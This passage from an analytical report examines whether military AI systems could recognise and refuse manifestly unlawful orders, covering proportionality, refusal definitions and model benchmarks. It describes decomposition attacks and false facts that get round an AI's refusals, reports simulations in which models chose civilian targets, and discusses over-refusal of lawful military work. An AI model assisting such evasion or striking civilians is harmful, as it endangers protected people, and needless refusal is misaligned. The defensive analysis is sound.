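Suppose a bomb would affect 1,000 square metres of housing, analysts expect one person for every 25 square metres at night, and a quarter of the people there would be killed or injured. The estimate is 1,000 ÷ 25 × 0.25, or 10 casualties. The real figure would be zero if the residents had fled, or 30 if each household had taken in two other households of the same size.

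The American method does not predict passing cars or pedestrians. It also leaves out weapon malfunctions and secondary explosions, such as from ammunition stored under a house. In the opening case, it would have missed the three children beside the truck unless somebody had seen them.

Software could do much of this better than people with tables. It could count people in live video, detect that a school has just let out, and recalculate the blast for a hundred release points. Proportionality depends on the harm an attacker expects, so this side of the comparison requires a good forecast, although the software's estimates of how many people are inside buildings would still be guesses.

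### When deaths are excessive

A forecast of ten deaths does not show whether ten is too many. Let H be the expected civilian harm, A the expected military advantage, and T(A) the greatest harm that this advantage can justify. An attack is disproportionate if

H > T(A).

Collateral damage estimation supplies H. The machine also needs A and the function T.

The military advantage of an attack often depends on facts far from the target, and a drone may have little information about them even with a perfect view of the target itself. Destroying a radio mast may be almost worthless if the enemy has ten others, but decisive if the mast is the last link to a division that the attacker is about to assault. The attack might even be a feint to draw troops away from the real objective. The Rome Statute's version of the crime refers to the "overall" military advantage, and several states declared when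 they joined Additional Protocol I that they would consider the advantage of an attack as a whole.

A commander could give his plans to a decision aid in a guarded headquarters, but could hardly give them to a drone. Plans also change, and a target's value depends partly on the commander's judgement of how his opponent will react. The broad rule is therefore more realistic for software that helps planners than for the weapon they send.

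The function T is harder still, because lives and military advantage have no common unit. Grimal and Pollard argue that people and objects can ultimately be given values and turned into code, and that machines could not assess proportionality otherwise. Such a machine would need these values, but that does not show that the right ones exist. In a footnote, they quote the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein, who holds that advantage and casualties are "incomparable in a quantifiable manner".

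Experienced people disagree about T even when they agree on the facts. In 2000 a committee advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. It thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh military advantage against civilian injuries differently. It also expected commanders with different backgrounds to disagree in close cases.

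Arkin's table is a simple version of T, with five steps. The software can look up the answer instantly, but whoever fills in the table and rates the target has already made the legal judgement. The prototype's values are also doubtful. A target of the highest importance justifies "high" collateral damage, which is the table's top category, so no damage rating rules out attacking such a target. The damage score combines harm to buildings with casualties among civilians, friendly troops and enemy fighters, although the proportionality rule does not count enemy fighters.

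Some comparisons are possible without a common unit. People can see that killing a hundred villagers to hit one sentry is excessive, and software might learn to recognise such cases too. But if the machine refuses only when every reasonable commander would call the deaths excessive, its rule is much closer to the narrow one, because it refuses only manifestly disproportionate attacks and leaves the rest to people.

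### Limits set by commanders

There is no set rate for weighing civilian casualties against military advantage, but commanders could set a fixed limit on casualties instead. The system would forecast civilian casualties and refuse any strike that exceeded the limit. Armed forces have used such limits, although usually to decide who must approve a strike. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American planners needed the defence secretary's approval for strikes that they expected to kill 30 or more civilians. That threshold did not determine whether a strike was lawful.

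A machine that used a fixed limit on civilian deaths as its legal test would assist some unlawful strikes and refuse some lawful ones. With a limit of five, it would assist a strike that kills four civilians and one sentry, but refuse one that kills six civilians and destroys a missile about to hit a city. Lowering the limit would prevent more strikes like the first but also block more like the second. No single number can fix this, because the limit ignores the target's military value.

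The limit can also change overnight. The New York Times reported in 2024 that an Israeli order at the start of the war in Gaza let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each risked killing up to 20 civilians. Israel said its forces had followed the law. A machine that would refuse to help bomb the house with the twelve neighbours under a limit of five would assist under a limit of 20, although nothing about the militant or his neighbours had changed. Planners may also treat the number as an allowance and stop looking for safer methods once the expected civilian deaths are below it.

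A more flexible system would let the commander rate each target and then apply a limit for that rating, as Arkin's prototype does. This would at least allow a higher limit for important targets. But a commander who wants an attack to go ahead can give the target the highest rating, and the machine has no independent information for checking it. The rating would still be useful as a record, since he would have to justify it later, and the software could flag ratings that differ sharply from those he had given similar targets. These checks would make dishonesty riskier for him, but the machine still couldn't calculate the military advantage itself.

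Engineers might instead train the software on strikes that military lawyers had approved or rejected, so that nobody would have to write down a formula. But most records of these decisions are secret, and they show what one armed force was willing to do. A system trained on the decisions of lax lawyers would reproduce their leniency, and its users might mistake that leniency for the law.

### Comparing one attack with another

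Comparing two ways of attacking the same target is a much easier task for the machine. If a small missile and a large bomb would both destroy the radar, but the missile would kill fewer civilians, the machine does not need to estimate what the radar is worth, because the military advantage is the same either way. It only has to compare two forecasts of civilian harm, measured in the same unit.

Much of the duty to take precautions has this form. Software could propose a different approach angle, a delayed fuse or a strike at three in the morning, and refuse an attack if the planner rejected a plainly safer method without giving a reason. This would catch breaches that no ordinary soldier would consider manifest, and would avoid most of the argument about T. For example, if the software found that the militant drives alone to work every day, it could propose striking him then, and the twelve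 neighbours might survive.

Grimal and Pollard show why even this comparison needs some knowledge of the commander's plans. They describe an infantryman with two grenades, one ordinary and one that can check for civilians before it explodes. He may want to save the second because he is about to enter a crowded district. A machine that always required the least harmful weapon would make him use it now, and more civilians might die an hour later. This is one reason they reject a rule that every attack must use the least harmful means available, whatever the wider mission requires.

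Methods of attack are also rarely equally effective. In Arkin's second simulation, the Hellfire missile would have endangered far fewer people than the bomb but would have been much less likely to destroy the convoy. The machine would then have to decide how much extra risk of failure an attacker must accept to save the people in the taxi, which brings military advantage back into the calculation. The comparison works best when the safer method puts the attacker at almost no disadvantage, as is the case with many precautions.

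### Autonomy Under Law

Newer proposals can use language models to read laws and orders that Arkin's team had to translate into logic by hand. One of the most detailed, the *Autonomy Under Law Architecture*, still leaves proportionality to people. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose it in *Law at the Speed of AI*. It would tie every AI agent to a person or organisation that answers for the agent's actions. They designed it for companies and governments in general and devote a section of the paper to defence.

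An armed force would register each system and convert its rules of engagement, targeting directives and mission plans into documents that software can apply. Each relevant paragraph of a plan would have a matching rule stating what it permits or forbids. Before the system acts, a component called the *legal interlock* would check the proposed action against these rules and allow it, deny it or refer it to a named commander. For especially serious kinds of attack, several officers would each have to approve the action through separate interlocks.

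The design is meant to work even when the radio link is lost. The force would load the rules before launch, and the system's authority would expire at set limits of area and time. In a fictional exercise, a search-and-rescue drone flies through mountains where it is likely to lose contact. An onboard chip checks every manoeuvre against the mission plan and rejects any outside it, with or without a link to headquarters.

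This makes the design less ambitious than the robot rules of engagement, although it may be easier to build. Blycha and colleagues write that the commander and the legal officer still judge distinction and proportionality, and software can only inform those judgements. The interlock would stop a drone from attacking outside its mission plan, but it would allow the bombing of the house and all twelve neighbours if the plan authorised it. The arrangement resembles Devitt's advance control directives and has the same weakness when the commander is planning the crime.

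The interlock could still help with precautions. It could support the duty to verify targets by rejecting intelligence whose origin or integrity it cannot verify. It would also record which officer approved an attack, under which instructions and on what data. The documents can incorporate current legislation and court decisions, so a state could try to write the proportionality rule into a mission plan. The software would then need the values that Arkin's table lacks.

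So far there is little evidence of how well the architecture works. Blycha and colleagues claim that its design prevents certain failures, but they acknowledge that this still needs a formal specification and an analysis of possible attacks on the system. Simulations comparing the architecture with existing controls are under way, but the researchers have not published the results, and they leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. They also warn that badly drafted rules can do more harm than they prevent. A clause that lets a drone attack "military vehicles" in a valley would protect a farmer's truck only if the drafter had defined the term carefully and the drone could use its camera to distinguish the truck from a military vehicle.

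## How "manifestly unlawful" could be defined for a machine

A court that tries a soldier asks whether a person of ordinary understanding would have found the order's illegality obvious in the circumstances. Engineers cannot simply apply that test to a machine, which may have more facts than the soldier but be worse at interpreting them. A drone might hold a week of video of a house, while the soldier who launches it has seen only the coordinates. But if men outside the house start shooting into the air, a soldier who is watching may recognise a wedding when the software detects only the rifles.

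A system that has more information than a soldier should not assist a crime just because the soldier couldn't have recognized it. The test should therefore be how the order would look to an ordinary person who had seen everything the system holds. The Leipzig judges did something similar when they considered that the submarine's crew had questioned the people in the lifeboats. But nobody can watch a week of video before each strike, and a person who did might still have no view on whether the strike was lawful.

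Some commentators whom Grimal and Pollard cite think that disobeying an unlawful order takes agency and "nuanced reasoning", which would rule out most machines. But people can do much of that reasoning when they write the rule. To do so, they have to break "obvious" down into conditions that software can check.

### Certain facts and settled law

An order's illegality can be hard to see because either the facts or the law is uncertain. An order is manifestly unlawful only if the evidence clearly shows what the attack would do and the law plainly forbids it. This division is original analysis, but criminal law similarly distinguishes mistakes of fact from mistakes of law.

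The Italian Penal Code, which Sergio quotes, excuses a person who carried out a criminal order if a mistake of fact led him to believe it was lawful. *Obeying Restraints* (2011), an article on the International Criminal Court, instead treats the superior orders defence as a specialised doctrine about mistakes of law. Vallini (2026), in *Guidance orders coercive orders*, relates the defence to both kinds of mistake and to psychological coercion. He argues that the same underlying rationale for excusing people has applied throughout, even as the official rule changed.

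Published work also supports the condition that the law must be settled. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* discusses soldiers who refuse to deploy because they think a war is illegal, and argues that an order is not "palpably illegal" when both sides have a plausible legal argument. *Obeying Restraints* notes that the jurist Antonio Cassese generally opposed the superior orders defence but allowed a possible exception where the law is "obscure or highly controversial". The article's example is the 1948 trial of the German high command, where the judges found it uncertain whether the law had allowed an army to make prisoners of war build fortifications.

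| | The law is settled | The law is disputed |
|---|---|---|
| **The facts are certain** | Shooting prisoners who have laid down their arms: manifestly unlawful | Bombing a refinery whose only link to the war is that its profits fund the enemy: not manifestly unlawful |
| **The facts are uncertain** | Firing on men in the water who may be helpless or may be trying to fight on: not manifestly unlawful | Bombing a refinery that may or may not fund the enemy: not manifestly unlawful |

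States disagree about whether targets like the refinery are lawful. Zademack explains in *Varying Rules of Engagement* that the United States counts objects that merely sustain the enemy's war effort as contributing to military action. It has bombed oil facilities that funded the Islamic State and drug plantations with assumed ties to the Taliban. Most other states think the link between such income and the fighting is too remote. A drone could not resolve that disagreement even if it had perfect information about the refinery's accounts.

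Doubt about the facts and doubt about the law also call for different remedies. Another pass with the camera might show whether the men in the water are helpless, and until then a lawyer could add little. For the refinery, the system needs a legal ruling rather than more footage.

An order can be clearly illegal even when the facts about its target are uncertain. Under Additional Protocol I, an attacker who is unsure whether an object is military must treat it as civilian. If a commander orders a drone to bomb a building "whatever it is", it is quite certain that nobody has checked what is inside. The illegality comes from that failure to check, so the order can be manifestly unlawful even if the building might turn out to be a barracks.

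A system may also be unsure which of several things it sees, when attacking any of them would be a crime. Let s stand for one possible version of the facts and p(s) for its probability on the evidence. Let K be the set of versions in which settled law forbids the attack. The order is manifestly unlawful if

sum of p(s) over all s in K ≥ c,

where c is the certainty that the designers require. Take a truck that has a 60 per cent chance of being an ambulance full of wounded, a 37 per cent chance of carrying farm labourers and a 3 per cent chance of carrying fighters. The system does not know what the truck is, but it is 97 per cent certain that the law forbids the attack. With c at 95 per cent, the system would refuse.

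Disputed versions add nothing to this sum, however likely they are. The designers must still decide how the software recognises the versions that belong in K, and four possible definitions of a manifestly unlawful order offer different ways to do this.

### A list of forbidden acts

The simplest definition is a closed list of people and objects that the system refuses any order to attack. Galliott and Scholz published one version, MinAI, which covers protected symbols, sites and signs of surrender.

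National manuals contain longer lists. The US Department of Defense's manual, as Zademack summarises it, includes medical facilities, places of worship, historic monuments and undefended villages. A camera can identify a mosque, but deciding whether a village is undefended requires a legal conclusion about the people in and around it. The American manual also lists things that always count as military objectives, including facilities where combatants are sheltering. A church where soldiers are sheltering would be on both lists, so a programmer who copied them would have to decide which one prevails. The German manual avoids this problem by having no automatic targets and requiring attackers to apply the treaty's definition of a military objective every time.

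A list works only if the software recognises the entries reliably, somebody keeps the listed sites up to date, and each entry includes the exceptions that the law makes. Each exception gives the software one more thing to judge, but a list without exceptions blocks lawful attacks. Lists also become outdated, and Osiel (1998), in *Obeying Orders*, warns that the criteria for manifest illegality are vulnerable to frequent changes in methods of warfare. A cyberattack that cuts the power to a hospital's ventilators may kill patients just as a bomb would, but its target is a substation, which may not be on the list.

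### A probability of illegality

A second definition uses a probability instead of a list: *the system refuses if the probability that the order is unlawful exceeds 95 per cent.* This wording is original to this report. Arkin's governor also had a threshold, but it applied only to the certainty with which the robot had identified its target. "What each rule does with the same orders" derives a threshold from the harm caused by refusing a lawful order and by obeying an unlawful one.

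The system's probabilities should be calibrated, so that about ninety-five of every hundred orders it rates 95 per cent likely to be unlawful really are. Engineers can check this only against a large set of orders whose legality has been established, and courts have ruled on very few. *Obeying Restraints* reports Osiel's concern that this law often remains unclear because so little of it has come before judges.

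Even an accurate estimate of the probability that an order is unlawful mixes doubt about the facts with doubt about the law. If there is an 80 per cent chance that a group of men have surrendered, an order to shoot them scores 80 per cent. An order to bomb a refinery gets the same score if there is an 80 per cent chance that a court would rule against it. Two more minutes of video might move the first score to 99 or 5 per cent, but more video would not change the second, because the doubt is about the law. If the designers set the threshold at 75 per cent, the system would refuse the refinery strike as manifestly unlawful even though governments openly disagree about it. A threshold near 100 per cent would nearly always exclude such disputes, but the system would also obey many orders to shoot men who had probably surrendered.

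The definition's advantage is that it covers every case, including those nobody listed in advance. For example, a massacre of villagers who carry no emblem gets a high score if the software correctly identifies what is happening.

### Agreement among military lawyers

Designers could instead measure how settled the law is by asking military lawyers. Under this test, which is this report's own analysis, *the system refuses an order if at least 19 out of 20 military lawyers, shown the same file, would call it unlawful.* Grimal and Pollard want a machine to operate as though it were a military lawyer, but they do not ask how many lawyers would agree with it.

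Twenty lawyers can't meet before every strike, so the system would have to predict their verdict. Engineers would show panels thousands of real or invented files and train the software on the answers. The panels would need to be large. If 15 per cent of all military lawyers would call a strike lawful, a random panel of twenty has about an 18 per cent chance of including at most one dissenter, and the software would sometimes learn to treat a disputed question as settled.

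The choice of lawyers for the panel matters more. Twenty American lawyers might almost unanimously accept the refinery as a target and twenty Germans almost unanimously reject it, so the law would still be disputed despite the near-agreement within each panel. Grimal and Pollard expect differences between national instructions to reappear as national bias in the machines each state programs. A panel from several states would reduce this problem, although a government may not want foreign lawyers to help decide when its weapons fire.

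Lawyers can also agree about things that no ordinary person would notice. In the Kafr Qasim "black flag" judgment, Halevy excluded illegality that only a legal expert could detect. Twenty lawyers given an afternoon might all find that a planner had skipped a required step, which is clearly illegal but would hardly be obvious to a gunner. A state that adopted this definition would hold the machine to a stricter standard than its soldiers. It could stay closer to the soldier's test by giving the panel five minutes and no law books.

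The Orders Project's *Sourcebook* (2025) describes an American service that connects military personnel who face questionable orders with experienced attorneys. A rough check on the panel's verdicts could be whether a soldier with all the facts would still need to call one of these attorneys. If so, the illegality was probably not manifest in Halevy's sense.

### The words of the order

Under the last definition, *the system refuses if the order describes an act that the law forbids, assuming everything in the order is true.* The system does not use data from cameras or other sensors to decide. Osiel summarises the law for soldiers similarly, saying that they cannot use following orders as an excuse when an order's illegality would be immediately obvious to anyone "on its face". The exclusion of sensor data is added for machines.

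This definition needs an order in words and a language model that can interpret it. The model immediately classes an order to take no prisoners as manifestly unlawful, and no decoy or painted emblem can affect the result. Engineers can test the software on thousands of written orders before deployment. A decision aid that receives only text may have nothing else to examine.

Judging an order by its wording fails when the words reveal too little. A set of coordinates describes no crime, and neither does "You know what to do", which was all Calley first said to Meadlo. The software could also refuse a harmless request because of its wording, for example if an intelligence officer pastes in an intercepted enemy order to kill prisoners and asks for a translation.

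Osiel identifies three features that make illegality manifest: procedural irregularity, moral gravity and the clarity of the legal prohibition. Software could look for irregularities, such as a missing signature or an officer outside the chain of command. But Osiel points out that the three features often conflict. The unlawful order at Kafr Qasim came through the ordinary chain of command, and an officer who bypasses the chain in an emergency may be giving a lawful order. A system should therefore question an irregular order, but should not treat it as manifestly unlawful because of the irregularity alone.

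### An order to strike a hospital

The four definitions differ most visibly when a target can lose its protection. Suppose a commander orders a drone to destroy a hospital in an enemy town. At first the hospital is marked and quiet. Later a patrol reports gunfire from it. Finally, enemy fighters keep attacking from the building after the commander's side has warned them to stop.

Under the Geneva Conventions, a hospital keeps its special protection unless somebody uses it to commit acts harmful to the enemy outside its humanitarian duties. Even then, the protection ends only after a warning has gone unheeded, and the warning must set a reasonable time limit in all appropriate cases. The ICRC's 1952 commentary accepted that troops who met heavy fire from every window of a hospital as they approached would shoot back without delay. *Reaffirming IHL's specific protection of hospitals* (Rao and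 Breitegger, 2025) adds that a strike must be a last resort. The hospital must also have become a military objective, and the attack must still satisfy the rules on proportionality and precautions. The patients remain protected throughout. Nobody may attack the wounded and sick, and the ICRC includes newborn babies and maternity cases in that group.

The percentages in the table are invented. The table assumes a list that includes all hospitals without exceptions, and an order that mentions the gunfire and the warning once they have happened.

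| Situation | List | Probability above 95% | 19 of 20 lawyers | Words of the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked and quiet | Refuse | Refuse (99%) | Refuse | Refuse |
| Gunfire reported, no warning given | Refuse | Obey (85%) | Refuse | Obey |
| Attacks continue after an unheeded warning | Refuse | Obey (20%) | Obey | Obey |

While the hospital is quiet, the definitions agree. MinAI as published might allow the strike, because the hospital is not an unexpected object.

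They differ on the report of gunfire. The shots may have come from the next street or from a guard, since medical staff may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients. Galliott and Scholz reason that an enemy who attacks a MinAI weapon's seeker in self-defence is not behaving as a humanitarian object would, so the restraint is no longer needed. By that reasoning, this hospital could lose its protection because a guard fired at something he took for a threat.

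Nobody has given a warning, regardless of who fired. If no troops are under fire, the strike is unlawful in every likely version of the facts, and nearly all of the lawyers should notice. An ordinary soldier who has never heard of the warning rule might think the hospital had become a lawful target. The probability falls to 85 per cent because the system cannot rule out a warning by radio or nearby troops under fire. A better connection to the force's records could raise the probability back above the threshold even if nothing changed at the hospital.

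The system that reads only the order changes its answer for a much worse reason, which is that the commander has written "from which the enemy is firing" after the word "hospital" and the system accepts this as true. The order does not mention a warning, but the attack it describes could still be lawful, because troops under heavy fire may not have to wait.

When the attacks continue after the warning, only the list still produces a refusal. That is a false refusal if the strike is proportionate and nothing less would stop the attacks. An exception for unheeded warnings would correct this, but the software would then have to establish who is firing, what the warning demanded and when it expired. A closed list was supposed to avoid those judgements. The lawyers now probably disagree about proportionality, so the system obeys. Under the narrow rule, obeying means only that the strike is not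 manifestly unlawful. It may still be unlawful, and the planners still have to decide whether the expected patient deaths are excessive.

The law is less settled when the harmful act is milder than shooting, such as a doctor reporting troop movements by radio from the roof. *The notion of "acts harmful to the enemy" under international humanitarian law* (2020) calls the concept "largely uncharted". The ICRC's post *Requirement to provide medical care to one's own forces* describes a disagreement about medical personnel, in which the legal scholar Marco Sassòli would in effect require direct participation in hostilities, while most commentators set a lower threshold. The post agrees with the majority but separates the loss of protection into two steps, the first of which removes only the special protection. The ICRC's *Attacks on the medical mission* (2026) says that parties often interpret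 the exception opportunistically.

Some legal disputes do not affect whether an attack is lawful. *Critique of the ICRC* disputes the organisation's view that medical units cannot regain their protection after a harmful act, even if they return to purely humanitarian work. If fighters leave a hospital and it goes back to treating patients, lawyers may disagree about its special status. But a building that the enemy neither uses nor plans to use again is not a military objective, so bombing it is unlawful whichever view is right. The software should therefore check whether serious interpretations of the law disagree about the attack itself. If it treated every open question about hospitals as legal doubt, it would assist attacks that all sides of the dispute consider unlawful.

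### A plan in harmless pieces

Instead of giving a single order, someone using a decision aid can divide an unlawful plan into requests that each look innocent. A planner who intends to massacre a village might ask which day the market is busiest, which roads lead out, how long it would take to close them, and which munition covers an area of 200 metres by 100. The first three answers would be just as useful for delivering food, and the fourth question is an ordinary one about weapons. Security researchers call this method a decomposition attack when people use it to get forbidden help from chatbots.

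None of the four definitions catches the plan if the system examines each request separately. Each request on its own has no forbidden target, no high probability of a crime, nothing to alarm a lawyer and nothing unlawful in its wording. If the system examines the requests together, the lawyers' test and the probability rule might catch the plan, because the combination of a crowded market, closed roads and an area weapon has few lawful explanations.

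Grimal and Pollard come closest to a published answer. Their system repeats its checks when an order contains several instructions, and it can respond to a breach in three ways. In passive refusal, it tells the commander what it has found and lets him give a similar order. In active refusal, it rejects the order at once but still accepts similar ones. In preventative refusal, it also puts safeguards in place so that nobody can issue similar orders again. Preventative refusal would stop a planner from rewording a rejected request until the system accepts it. But it starts only after the system has recognised a request as unlawful, so it would not stop a careful planner who never makes a recognisably unlawful request.

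The system therefore needs memory across conversations, and preferably across users. This is awkward in a headquarters, where different people properly do different parts of the work and secrecy rules keep some of them from seeing the rest. The market question may come from an intelligence analyst and the munition question from an air planner who have never met. It is also uncertain whether their requests belong to one plan, and for most of the planning this will be too uncertain for the illegality to be manifest.

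Somebody must eventually combine the place, the time and the weapon to carry out the attack. A check on the finished strike plan draws on more evidence than any check on the earlier questions and requires less guesswork about motives. However, it comes late, and it fails if the planner uses the answers to complete the plan on paper or with another program.

### False facts in the order

A commander can also give the order in one piece but lie about the target. He might tell the decision aid that the hospital closed last month and the enemy now uses it as a barracks. If that were true, the strike could be lawful. He might also believe it himself because an informant lied to him.

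The law deals with this by placing the blame on the superior. Under the Italian provision that Sergio quotes, the official who ordered a crime is always liable, while a subordinate who was mistaken about the facts is not. The Leipzig court used similar reasoning in 1921 when it acquitted Karl Neumann, a German submarine commander who had sunk the British hospital ship Dover Castle in 1917. The German admiralty had told its captains that the Allies were using hospital ships for military purposes, and had ordered attacks on them in response. The court acquitted Neumann because he had believed he was carrying out a lawful reprisal. That same summer, it convicted the two lieutenants from the Llandovery Castle case, who did not have this excuse.

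Shifting the blame to the liar is fair to a deceived subordinate, but it does not protect the people on the ship. Since a machine needs no excuse, its designers should care more about whether it can detect the lie. Authentication, the first step in Grimal and Pollard's test, confirms who sent an order but not whether its contents are true. A system that judges only the words of the order cannot detect the lie, because it has to take the commander's claim as true. The lawyers' test has the same problem if the file contains only that claim.

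A system should require some support for claims without which an order would be obviously illegal, such as "the hospital is empty" or "the prisoners have escaped and picked up rifles". That support should not come from the person giving the order, but could be recent video or a report from another unit. The system can accept other claims, such as "the mortar fires at dawn", without proof. This would be more practical than distrusting everything a commander says, which would lead to constant refusals because commanders often know things from secret sources that they cannot load into software.

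Warnings are easier to verify than gunfire because the attacker's own side issues them. A force could log each warning's time, wording and deadline. If a commander claims a warning has expired but the log contains no such warning, the system has a good reason to stop. However, a corrupt staff could enter a false warning as easily as a false target.

### A draft definition

The following wording is original analysis. It combines the two kinds of certainty with the lessons from split orders and false facts:

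An order is manifestly unlawful for a military AI system if the evidence available to the system leaves no reasonable doubt that the law of war forbids the ordered act under every interpretation that states seriously defend. The system considers the act together with any connected orders it knows of. If the law presumes the target is protected, a claim in the order that the target has lost protection counts only if evidence independent of the person giving the order supports it.

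Under this definition, the system refuses to strike the quiet hospital. It also refuses after the gunfire if the records reliably show that nobody has given a warning and no troops are under fire. It assists once the log contains an unheeded warning and video shows the attacks continuing. The last sentence of the definition deliberately departs from the requirement that the facts be certain. An unsupported claim that a hospital is empty might be true, but the law already requires attackers to treat such places as protected when in doubt.

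"No reasonable doubt" still needs a numerical threshold or a test, which the software must meet in rain and darkness as well as in good light. "Seriously defend" is open to abuse, because a government that wants to commit a crime can publish a legal opinion in favour of it. The American torture memoranda, for example, should not lead a machine to treat the ban on torture as disputed. The wording leaves open who decides which interpretations are serious.

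Two units can repeat the same informant's lie, and the system will count it as two independent pieces of evidence. It will also wrongly refuse lawful orders from a commander who relies on one excellent secret source. A weapon that receives only coordinates may be unable to recognise that its target is protected. Most disproportionate attacks do not count as manifestly unlawful under this definition, except for extreme ones such as killing a hundred villagers to hit a sentry. Orders to arrest legislators or seize a parliament in peacetime do not count either, because the definition covers only the law of war.

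The definition also leaves out moral gravity. If a press officer asks a system to edit footage of a captured pilot for broadcast, the facts are certain, and the Third Geneva Convention plainly forbids exposing prisoners to public curiosity. The system would have to refuse, just as it would have to refuse to help kill him. A state that finds this excessive could restrict the definition to war crimes, or to acts that kill or injure. The definition would also fail to cover a new way of harming people that everyone finds revolting but no settled rule yet forbids, and this gap would be harder to fix.

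## How well AI systems recognise unlawful orders

A definition of a manifestly unlawful order is useful only if software can tell such orders from lawful ones. Several public tests give language models written requests and count how often they refuse. But a model may refuse because it has recognised an illegal act or because its training makes it avoid violent subjects. If every request in a test is unlawful, the score is the same in both cases, and a program that refused everything would score 100 per cent. A test therefore also needs lawful orders, to show how often a model refuses them by mistake.

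### Requests for help with war crimes

*From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) tested eight language models with 322 requests for help with acts that international humanitarian law forbids. The requests are based on the 161 rules in the ICRC's study of customary law. One asks which weapons cause the most damage regardless of the harm to civilians, and another asks how to force medical or religious staff to fight on the front lines. Both are questions about methods rather than orders to attack a particular target.

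Each request was a single message with no follow-up. Three language models voted on whether each reply refused the request and whether it included any explanation, and the researchers checked some of the verdicts by hand. They also repeated the test with a standing instruction that listed acts prohibited in war and told the model being tested to mention that these acts are illegal where relevant.

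| Model | Refused | Refused with an explanation | Refused with an explanation, given the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 24.5% | 98.5% |
| o3-mini | 99.1% | 7.8% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 36.0% | 91.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.8% | 80.1% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.0% | 56.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.5% | 74.1% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.2% | 35.4% | 58.7% |
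| Mistral Large | 88.8% | 70.5% | 93.2% |

Mistral Large failed to refuse 36 of the 322 requests, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused them all. These are good results for such blunt requests, but they don't show why the models refused. The models' explanations are better evidence of whether they recognised that a request was unlawful. o3-mini refused almost everything but explained fewer than one refusal in twelve, so it is unclear whether it had identified a legal rule. Even an explained refusal is weak evidence of this, because the judges also accepted explanations that cited ethical concerns or a company's own policy.

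The added instruction raised every model's share of explained refusals, but it also specified in advance which acts were illegal. It must also have made Mistral Large refuse more often, since the model gave explained refusals to 93 per cent of the requests with the instruction but refused only 89 per cent without it.

Mavi and colleagues wrote some lawful counterparts to their requests, such as a question about how troops can clearly distinguish themselves from civilians, but the refusal rates they report cover only the unlawful requests. The counterparts would also be an easy test, because they are about how to obey the law. A model could answer all of them and still refuse to help plan a lawful attack on an artillery battery.

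*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes the refusal rates as encouraging but fragile, with no guarantee that they would persist in longer conversations or when a model acts more autonomously.

### Lawful questions and examinations

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models mistakenly refuse to answer legitimate military questions, using a set prepared with the help of veterans. They argue that today's models refuse many such questions, particularly about violence, terrorism and military technology.

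A model could get a perfect result on this test by refusing nothing, or on the one by Mavi and colleagues by refusing everything, but it would then fail the other test completely. An army cannot simply combine a model's two scores, because the requests cover different subjects and differ in much more than legality. In addition, the veterans' questions ask for information, so a model that answers them might still refuse a lawful order to attack.

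*ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests 21 commercial models on 519 prompts based on military doctrine and scores accuracy and refusal separately. The prompts are sorted by the stages of a decision, from observing a situation to acting on it. The paper reports critical gaps in the models' safety for military use. Separate scores are useful because a commander may not notice a wrong answer but will know when the model has given none. However, accuracy on questions about doctrine mostly measures knowledge.

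Newer models have plenty of that knowledge. Boyce (2026) reports that panels at the US Army War College gave ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 the college's oral comprehensive examination, and no examiner failed any of them. An officer who passed it could probably explain when soldiers must disobey. But an officer or a model given only a set of coordinates could still unknowingly approve a strike on a school.

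### Models that choose the targets

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) observed what models do when they select attacks themselves. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 made turn-by-turn decisions for states in 90 simulated crises across three regions. Drinkall counted strikes on civilian objects and on objects with both civilian and military uses, and gave strikes a simulated casualty value to measure how much civilian harm the models would tolerate.

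All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The mean casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Some of that increase might be lawful, because more important targets can appear as a war worsens. But a test that sends one message at a time could not have detected the increase.

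GPT-4o was tested in both this study and the one by Mavi and colleagues. It refused nearly 99 per cent of the requests for help with war crimes, yet it chose civilian targets when it had to run a simulated war. These results are compatible because the illegality was in the wording of the requests in the first test, whereas in the second the model had to recognise it in its own plan. An autonomous system would face the second task much more often.

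The study measures the models' conduct, so a high breach rate could mean that a model failed to recognise an unlawful attack or that it recognised one and chose it anyway. Nobody ordered the models to attack anything, so the study cannot show how often they would refuse lawful or unlawful orders. Drinkall does not claim that every decision in the simulations had one right answer, or that versions of the models adapted for armed forces would behave the same way.

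### Naming the rule that applies

Of these studies, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how well models recognise illegality. The researchers built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and had two military law experts annotate each one. A model reads each scenario and recommends a course of action. The legal part of the test includes human shields, cultural sites, proportionality and military objectives next to protected buildings.

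The researchers score legal performance in two ways. The *compliance score* is the share of legal constraints that the recommendation respects. The other score measures whether the model noticed them:

constraint identification rate = constraints correctly mentioned ÷ all constraints that apply.

Using both scores helps to separate luck from recognition. A model that recommends a lawful attack without mentioning the hospital next door may have selected that target for reasons unrelated to the hospital. If a model mentions the hospital and still recommends bombing it, the model has recognised the constraint but not followed it.

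However, the identification rate does not penalise false alarms. If three constraints apply to an attack, a model that names only those three scores 100 per cent, but so does a model that lists them with seven irrelevant ones. If a refusal rule relied on such lists, the second model would stop many lawful attacks. Similarly, a model that never recommends an attack would presumably comply with almost every constraint. The benchmark's separate score for tactical quality should expose some of that excessive caution, but poor timing and other mistakes also lower that score. The benchmark doesn't count refusals of lawful orders, because it gives the model a problem to solve and not an order.

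Li and colleagues tested nine models. The best closed models, which their developers do not release for others to run, mostly stayed within the law. Small models designed for limited hardware had violation rates approaching 70 per cent. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers compressed models to save memory or removed information from the scenarios. These conditions matter for a drone that has to carry its own computer and may lose its radio link. The safest models in the benchmark are therefore probably the hardest to put on board. Requiring a model to reason in writing before answering reduced violations, but a drone may not have time for that.

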